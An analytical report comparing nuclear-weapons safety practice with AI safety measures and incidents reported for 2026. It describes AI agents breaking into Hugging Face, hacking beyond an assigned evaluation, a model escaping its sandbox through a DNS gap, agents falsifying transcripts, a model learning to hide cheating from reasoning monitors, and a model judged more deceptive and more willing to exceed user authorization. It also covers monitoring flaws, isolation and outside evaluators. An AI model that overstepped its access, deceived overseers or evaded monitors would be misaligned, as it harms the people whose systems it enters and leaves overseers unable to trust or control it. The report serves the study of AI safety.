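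Many AI failures also do much less damage than a nuclear accident. AISI could end its runs within an hour, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that drove the attack, while Palomares still has contaminated soil sixty years later. Some of the harm is harder to undo, however, because stolen data cannot be taken back. A malicious package that one of Anthropic's models published was online for only about an hour, but it ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials stolen from one company to get further into that company's systems.

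The limited harm from failures makes AI easier to study. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts showing what individual agents did and much of their reasoning, whereas Sandia's engineers had to work out what happened at Goldsboro from damaged parts. A developer could also test a barrier with 3,000 runs far more cheaply than Sandia could test 3,000 switches. If the barrier never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.1 percent per run.

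That advantage has two limits. First, AI agents can falsify the evidence, which a burned switch can't do. The investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Second, a clean test record applies outside the test only if the model behaves the same way there. Anthropic's models mistook real systems for simulated ones, so a model's behavior when it thinks nothing is real may be a poor guide to its behavior otherwise.

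Anthropic and OpenAI each say that the safeguards on their released products would have blocked or detected the behavior in their own cases. If so, ordinary use poses much less risk to the public than the tests suggest. But the companies have an interest in that conclusion, and the agents in these cases ran without those safeguards.

### The claims that survive

The sizes of these differences are unknown, so the nuclear accident rate doesn't provide even a rough minimum or maximum for the AI accident rate. Some weaker claims are still valid because they don't depend on a rate.

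The most secure conclusion is that organizations entrusted with a dangerous technology have repeatedly had serious accidents, even when they had money, expertise and strong reasons to avoid them. Strategic Air Command did, and in 2026 so did two leading AI developers and AISI, a government institute whose job is to find AI risks, though AISI's accident did much less damage. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that such accidents happen, but not that every organization will have them.

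Early counts are also likely to be too low. The longest private list of American nuclear accidents is twice as long as the official one, and the military's secret compilation is about thirty times as long. A search raised Anthropic's count for the same models from zero to three in two days.

It's also plausible that warnings often reach people who don't recognize them or can't act on them. The 1967 compilation never reached Sandia's safety engineers, and people at OpenAI learned of the message board weeks before the attack. This claim is weaker than the others because it relies on hindsight. Investigators look for warnings after an accident and usually find some, but nobody counts the similar alerts that led to nothing, so we can't know how many false alarms a more cautious organization would have had to act on.

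## Which nuclear safety practices could apply to dangerous AI systems

A nuclear safety practice can be worth copying even though nobody can forecast AI accidents from nuclear accident rates. Locking bombs into their racks made sense whether crews accidentally dropped one every year or every ten years. By the end of 2026, AI developers had adopted or proposed rough counterparts to most of the practices that made nuclear weapons safer, but some of those practices worked for reasons that don't apply to software.

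### Safety goals and safety cases

Carl Walske's 1968 limits gave weapon designers a target of no more than a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear detonation in any one accident. The nearest AI counterpart is a written safety argument with no numerical limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

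OpenAI hopes such documents will eventually amount to safety cases, which safety-critical industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. On November 18, it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them.

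The September guidelines mostly list steps for developers, which a reviewer can check. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognizes a test, block the run if that rate exceeds a set threshold, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company.

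A numerical limit would be harder to defend. Testing a barrier 3,000 times without a break-in bounds its failure rate at 0.1 percent, which would still have allowed about 141 break-ins in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. Lowering the bound to one break-in in 141,006 runs would take roughly 420,000 clean tests, under conditions that the model couldn't tell from real use. Walske had asked what "one in a million" was a fraction of, and that question matters even more for AI because a developer can quickly multiply its runs.

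On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The main metric would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures the company has published.

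A perplexity limit is a bit like a cap on a bomb's yield. It may limit how much harm an accident could do, but it doesn't show how likely one is. OpenAI's proposed condition for crossing the first limit is closer to a safety requirement, because it concerns whether people can still reliably monitor the model.

### What a bomb has and an AI system lacks

Weapon engineers could defend a one-in-a-million figure because they knew a simple condition that kept a weapon safe. If a weapon is one-point safe and no energy reaches its detonators, a crash or fire should not cause a nuclear explosion, except when several weapons are packed close together. Strong and weak links maintain that condition. The engineers had to learn how burning plastic conducts electricity, but they did not need to foresee every crash.

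Nobody knows an equally simple condition for an AI system. The abilities that make a model useful also let it do harm, so an agent that can repair a company's software may also be able to break into it. Cutting the model off from the internet blocks some routes to harm, but its output can still reach the world through an employee who runs its code or through training data for a later model.

A nuclear weapon deters an enemy even while its firing circuit is blocked, so designers can keep the circuit blocked for the weapon's whole life, but an AI agent is useful only while it acts. Weapon designers could also use signs such as heat to distinguish accidents from normal conditions, and build parts that fail permanently in a fire. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on an evaluation OpenAI had given them, and no similar sign distinguished the attack from the assigned work.

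The closest AI equivalent of a weak link is a default that stops the system. OpenAI recommends that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. But the automatic pause works only if a monitor has already recognized that something is wrong, whereas a capacitor in a fire fails because it gets hot, whether or not anyone has noticed the fire.

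### Isolation and the two-person rule

Keeping the nuclear core out of the bomb was the strongest protection weapons had. The counterpart for AI is keeping a model off the internet. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI restructured its research systems so that frontier training takes place in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, with no live internet access. OpenAI tests these sandboxes by having its strongest models try to escape.

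The isolation has already failed once, on September 20, after OpenAI had begun tightening its systems. A model in training exploited a gap in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, and reached an outside chatbot. People could look into an early bomb and see that the capsule was missing, but they can't tell at a glance that a large network has no gap, and a capable model may be searching for one.

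Isolation also mostly ends with training. Once a model passes to internal use, OpenAI's employees can give it access to more of the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. The company then relies more on monitoring and on alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers intend. An agent doing office work has to be connected all day, whereas crews could keep an early bomb in two pieces until they needed it.

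OpenAI's September guidelines come closest to the military's two-person rule in their approval process. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. This protects against one executive's bad judgment. It is weaker than the military rule because two people handling a bomb can see what the other is doing, while the managers review only a document. The managers also all work for a company that wants to release the model.

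The guidelines would also hold the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. That might make them more careful, but it might also discourage them from reporting problems, as Sagan found among officers who expected blame.

### Whether more layers help

OpenAI calls its overall approach defense in depth, meaning that if one layer of protection fails, others should prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert. The objection from normal accident theory is that added layers interact in unplanned ways, share hidden weaknesses and make people complacent.

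Safeguards on AI systems can also interfere with each other. For example, a developer might penalize a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. The model might then learn to cheat without writing about it, and monitors that read its reasoning would miss the cheating. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning.

Monitoring can also make staff complacent. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined OpenAI's monitoring between July 21 and August 11. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had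 not verified this. Staff who trusted the flawed monitor would have had less reason to worry about gaps elsewhere.

Even a working monitor may not stop an AI agent immediately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection. The system also adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it watches, which creates a constant temptation to reduce the monitoring.

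However, safety layers did stop detonations. At Goldsboro, the arm/safe switch held, and an objection in principle to every added layer would also apply to that switch.

Goldsboro supports both arguments because the breakup of the aircraft made the rack and the pins fail together but did not move the switch. Layers are worth adding if they fail for different reasons. Such layers are harder to build for AI, since many monitors are themselves AI models that may share the blind spots of the model they watch, and one agent can attack several layers in turn. An isolated network and a stop control that the model can't reach are reasonably different from each other. Adding a third AI monitor to two similar ones probably helps much less, so the objection is stronger there.

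### Safety engineers who don't work for the operator

Sandia's engineers answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Energy Department, instead of the generals who put the weapons on alert. They could keep objecting to the W69 warhead for years without losing their jobs, but they had no authority to remove it from bombers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On September 12 he committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. The resulting arrangements differ a good deal.

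| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's first four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Who | Six METR employees | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each on its own terms |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment; no internal Slack |
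| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Pilots, such as four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Terms vary; Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material |

Anthropic does not give every outside evaluator the same terms as METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a lowest tier whose members, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

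OpenAI's arrangements fall further short of its pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the research teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first duty on Amodei's list. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors may ask to talk to staff outside the approved list.

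Sandia had one advantage over evaluators at either company, because it had engineered the firing systems it worried about and could burn the parts in its own laboratory. METR's staff know only what the developer shows them. A separate METR report on Anthropic's pace of development came out in November with heavy redactions, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that these made the work harder for others to check.

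AI evaluators have one advantage over Sandia because they can publish their findings. Sandia's warnings about the W69 had little effect until a senator took an interest and a newspaper reported the dispute.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators place examiners inside large banks. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One large difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, while AI evaluators depend on a contract with the company they examine. On November 30, Amodei proposed closing part of that gap. Under his plan, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The plan was still a proposal in early December.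 Illinois is due to require audits of developers from 2028.

### Who reads the incident reports

The military's 1967 compilation of nuclear weapons incidents never reached Sandia's safety engineers during the Cold War, and this failure is an argument for sharing incident reports. AI developers now face reporting laws that never applied to nuclear units.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report | Deadline |
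|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
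| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

An Air Force unit must make its first report of a Broken Arrow, or nuclear weapons accident, within fifteen minutes. AI developers have longer to report incidents, which is understandable because a developer may need days to work out what its agents did, but that is too long to wait before warning others under attack. Hugging Face's own staff discovered the intrusion into its systems.

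A larger problem is that these laws, like the Pentagon's definition, mostly cover harm that has already happened. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to bring out that behavior. OpenAI's agents were in a test designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could probably argue either way about whether SB 53 applies. A near miss with no victims might go unreported under any of the three laws.

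Companies also have to decide which models the rules cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, before the attack, explains how the company would meet the Californian and European requirements. It applies to released models and only in some cases to models in internal use, although the best-documented accidents of 2026 all happened during testing.

California has since sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number will depend on how "loss of control" is defined, as the Pentagon's count of 32 nuclear weapons accidents depended on its definition of an accident. If even half of the cases are confirmed, the public knew of only a small share of the incidents.

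Sharing accident reports is harder for AI companies than it was for the military in one way, because the companies compete with one another. A single government owned every American warhead, and only secrecy kept its engineers from reading its accident reports. A detailed report from an AI company may give away a trade secret or teach an attacker a method. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. These summaries can show a trend but are unlikely to help another company's engineers find the same fault in their own systems. Amodei's proposed legislation would have companies publish serious incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body by early 2027, which could share technical details among members.

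### Pauses and exposure

Ending airborne alert cut the risk of nuclear accidents quickly by cutting exposure. AI developers have made several smaller reductions of this kind.

- In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
- In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the DNS escape.
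- Later that month it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior in internal tests.
- In November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It continued smaller experiments and said it might wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

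These pauses are more like the Air Force's withdrawal of unmodified Mark 39 bombs for repair after Goldsboro than like the end of airborne alert. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year. Even if every risky activity had stopped on those days, exposure would have fallen only slightly, so most of the benefit has to come from repairs made during the pauses. OpenAI's decision to train without live internet access is more like ending airborne alert, because it permanently removes a hazardous condition.

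A pause also hurts an AI company more than grounding the bombers hurt the Air Force, which had missiles to cover the same targets. OpenAI has complained about the competitive disadvantage. Unlike a stored bomb, AI technology also keeps changing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

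Amodei therefore proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days each time they want to use a much more capable model to build its successor, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. He compares the wait to a reactor's control rod, in a passage quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*. The comparison is generous, because nobody can calculate how much safety 60 days provides the way engineers can calculate how many neutrons a control rod absorbs. The waiting period is closer to Sagan's advice for nuclear forces, which was to restore some of the time in which people might notice a mistake.

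Others think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban is also Perrow's remedy for systems whose accidents could be catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and argues that careful choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei's strategy requires him to believe the risks can be made that small. Careful work made bombs safer because engineers knew what they had to prevent, but AI developers have not yet shown that they know this for systems more capable than today's.

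### Systems already in use

The W69 warhead stayed on alert bombers until 1990, 21 years after Sandia developed the strong-link and weak-link safety design. AI developers have less excuse for such delays. Upgrading warheads meant returning thousands of them to a factory, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model or its safeguards for every user at once.

In the 1970s, officials preferred to wait for new weapons instead of refitting old ones. AI companies may be tempted to wait for the next model instead of fixing the current one, because they replace their models every few months. But a newer model isn't always safer. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond what users had authorized.

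Old equipment can also undo new safeguards. Crews on F-4 fighters had to bypass one of the B61 bomb's safety devices because the aircraft couldn't send the right signals. AI agents could have a similar problem because they run on customers' computers, with whatever permissions the customers give them. The METR and Redwood pilot found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

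Two problems have no real nuclear precedent. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. They can't recall those copies, whereas the Air Force always knew roughly where its warheads were, although it lost track of six for a day and a half in 2007. A flawed model can also pass its faults to other models if developers use it to write their training data or grade them. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking such uses so that the company can undo their effects.

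Glenn Fowler's 1974 letter asked for refits and, in the meantime, limits on ground alerts. Limiting alerts for the W69 took 16 years. A developer that finds a fault in a model already in use could take a similar step within days by restricting which tools and networks the model can reach while engineers look for a fix.
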